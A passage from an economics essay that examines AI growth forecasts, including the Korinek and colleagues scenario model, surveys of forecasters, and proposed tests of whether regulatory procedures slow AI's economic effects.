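In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The last number is 0.45 rather than 0.57 because the formula uses logarithms.) GDP rises by more than 8% because automation also makes capital more useful, so people invest more. By 2030 the stock of machines, buildings and software is 14% larger than it would have been without AI, which accounts for most of the other five percentage points.

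Growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario partly because everything in the formula rises at once. That rate is for a single year near the steepest part of the adoption curve, and the model does not project it to last.

Procedures have no variable of their own in this model, but they could act through two of its assumptions. One is how often people use AI. If a law requires a doctor or lawyer to do part of the work, people use AI for less of it. The effect is large. By the model's equations, halving the frequency of use in the extreme scenario, from 60 to 30%, cuts the gain in GDP from more than 40% to less than 20%. (Both figures are for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs immediately, which is why the first is higher than in the table.)

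The other is how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases the supply of capital by 3%. If the supply increased by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%. They choose the higher response partly because computing equipment takes only "a year or two" to build. That seems optimistic for the electricity it needs, given how long new power plants wait for a grid connection.

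New ideas add little in any scenario, because by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.07%, 0.20% or 0.61% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues explain that research "remains bottlenecked by physical tasks". In their equations, research takes the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so AI helps research only as much as it helps the economy as a whole. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research are about a third larger by 2030. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% a year to 2.02%, but the faster growth has had little time to add up. The 0.61% equals about four months of ordinary progress. If research stayed that much larger permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% higher, but most of that gain would take decades.

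These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of how much physical work slows research. The model doesn't include laboratories or clinical trials. It also leaves out the feedback in which AI research produces AI that automates more research, although the extreme scenario assumes very fast improvement from the start. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model for a general audience, reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

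The model also omits advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It leaves out recessions, financial crises, policy responses, catastrophes and the boost to demand from building data centres. Some reviewers doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, or thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

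Charles Jones, one of the paper's five authors, also wrote the weak-links paper with Tonetti and has worked at Anthropic since mid-2026. The two papers share a basic approach, in which slow tasks limit the gains from fast ones, so they are not independent support for it. The limit is weaker in the scenarios, which use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, compared with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

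### What forecasters assume about procedures

The forecasts below differ partly because they cover different periods. Some are also conditional, such as estimates of how fast the economy would grow if AI improved very quickly.

| Source | Date | Annual growth | Horizon | Assumption about procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | February 2025 | Half a point more than otherwise | Long run | Regulators and slow organisations hold AI back |
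| Karger and colleagues, overall median | March 2026 | About 2.5% | Around 2030 | Left to each forecaster |
| Karger and colleagues, fast AI progress | March 2026 | Roughly 3.5 to 4% | By about 2050 | Left to each forecaster |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | 4 to 5% | 10 to 15 years | One of several limits, along with demand for human services |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | Year to January 2030 | Part of how often people use AI |
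| Amodei | 2026 | 10 to 15% | Once very capable AI has spread | They slow adoption, but much less than in the past |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | November 2026 | No figure | None | Human and organisational change sets the pace |

Because growth compounds, an economy growing at 2.5% a year is 1.4 times its original size after 15 years, compared with 1.9 times at 4.5% and 5.9 times at 12.5%.

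Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey academic economists, AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. Participants predicted how the economy would develop, and then how it would develop under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

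Growth of 4% would be remarkable for a rich country, but it is modest for AI of that quality. Something other than a lack of AI ability must be keeping the experts' forecasts this low, but the median doesn't show whether it is procedures, weak demand, a shortage of machines or just caution about any number far from 2%.

Growth forecasts seem to be higher when people are asked about AI instead of growth. Korinek and colleagues had a polling company ask 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how often people would use it, and how much time it would save. They put each person's answers into their model, and the median result was growth of 5.3% a year. The typical respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Only 3,259 people answered all the necessary questions, and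 they may have thought more about AI than the rest.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to determine how soon its effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. Their view is broader than a claim about procedures, because it would also cover a hospital that needed nobody's permission but took three years to reorganise its wards around AI.

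Amodei also expects adoption to take time, though he thinks AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies. So he and Cowen could agree about AI's future abilities and about procedures slowing its adoption, yet still disagree about growth by a factor of four or more. Neither growth figure is based on a measurement of how much delay procedures cause.

### If forecasters underestimated AI, did they underestimate growth?

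Todd compared forecasts made over the previous 18 months with what happened, and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

An error about AI's abilities affects only part of a growth forecast, so the same correction does not by itself show that economists' medians are too low. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, for example, AI affects 30% of human work by 2030. If that share rises to 50% and everything else stays the same, the model's equations raise the gain in GDP from about 9% to about 16%. That is a big revision, but it is still far from the extreme scenario, which also requires people to use AI more often, gain more each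 time and leave more of the work entirely to machines.

Todd's results should therefore matter most to people whose growth forecasts were low because they expected AI to improve slowly. Someone who expected 5% growth in the late 2030s, after AI had learned to do most office work, now has reason to expect it sooner. But the speed of AI progress was not the main disagreement among the experts Karger and colleagues surveyed. Cowen already trusted the AI experts on capability, so Todd's results should hardly change his forecast.

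The errors about revenue are harder to dismiss, because revenue depends on customers as well as on the models. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. So superforecasters also underestimated how quickly people would start paying for AI, which is some evidence against the view that adoption must be slow.

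That error is still small relative to the economy. American GDP is more than $30 trillion, so $100 billion is about 0.3% of it, and some of the customers live in other countries. If forecasters missed by $50 billion, and customers gained three times what they paid, the extra benefit would be about 0.5% of GDP. A large error in a forecast about AI companies can therefore mean only a small error in a forecast of growth, at least while those companies are still a small part of the economy.

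Forecasts of fast growth have not done well so far either. The default run of Epoch AI's model predicted 23% growth for 2027, and nothing in the 2026 data suggests growth near that rate. Growth has been around 2.5% a year since 2023, very close to what the extra half a percentage point forecast by Cowen would produce. But this doesn't confirm his forecast if Carollo and colleagues are right that the pickup had older causes.

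### What would show that procedures are the cause?

Aggregate growth figures can't distinguish between the four explanations, because all four predict slow growth at first. The explanations differ in what they predict for particular firms and rules.

| Cause of slow growth | Firms that already use AI widely | Finished work waiting for approval | After a government relaxes a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
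| Procedures | Gain mainly in work that needs no approval | Piles up | Output rises soon |
| Slow change within firms | Gain little until they reorganise | Stays low | Little changes |
| Ordinary adoption lag | Gain a lot, but are few | Stays low | Little changes |
| Mismeasurement | Gain more than their sales show | Stays low | Little changes |

The evidence is mixed. The results at the software company that doubled its code output fit an adoption lag, because it made large gains within a year and few other firms had gone as far. Its gains were also larger in new projects than in old ones, which fits slow change within firms. The queue for grid connections is growing, but turbine shortages would hold back many of those projects anyway. In medicine, trials cause most of the delay, and only part of that delay is procedural.

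Prices can also help distinguish a human bottleneck from an ordinary adoption lag. If a compulsory human step becomes the limit, people licensed to do it should be able to charge more, while the work around it becomes cheaper. An ordinary lag gives licensed workers in particular no reason to earn more. A shortage of official reviewers leads to longer waits rather than higher pay, so researchers need to track both.

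Better data on AI use would also help. If the three scenarios start at 10% in mid-2026 and follow their assumed curves, people would be using AI for about 12, 16 or 19% of the work in suitable tasks by mid-2027. The Census survey mostly counts firms, so it can't reliably distinguish these paths. Surveying workers about how often they used AI for specific tasks, and what stopped them when they didn't, could distinguish the paths and show how often the obstacle was a rule.

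The clearest comparisons involve the same AI and the same work under different rules. Utah's prescription pilots offer such a comparison. If the acne service reaches the stage where a doctor checks only a weekly sample, researchers could compare its treatment cost, waiting time and number of patients per doctor with those in neighbouring states that still require a doctor to approve each prescription. A large difference within a year or two would mean that the approval requirement had been the limit. If few patients used the service even then, or if clinics elsewhere matched its results with a doctor still approving every case, the limit would have to be something else.
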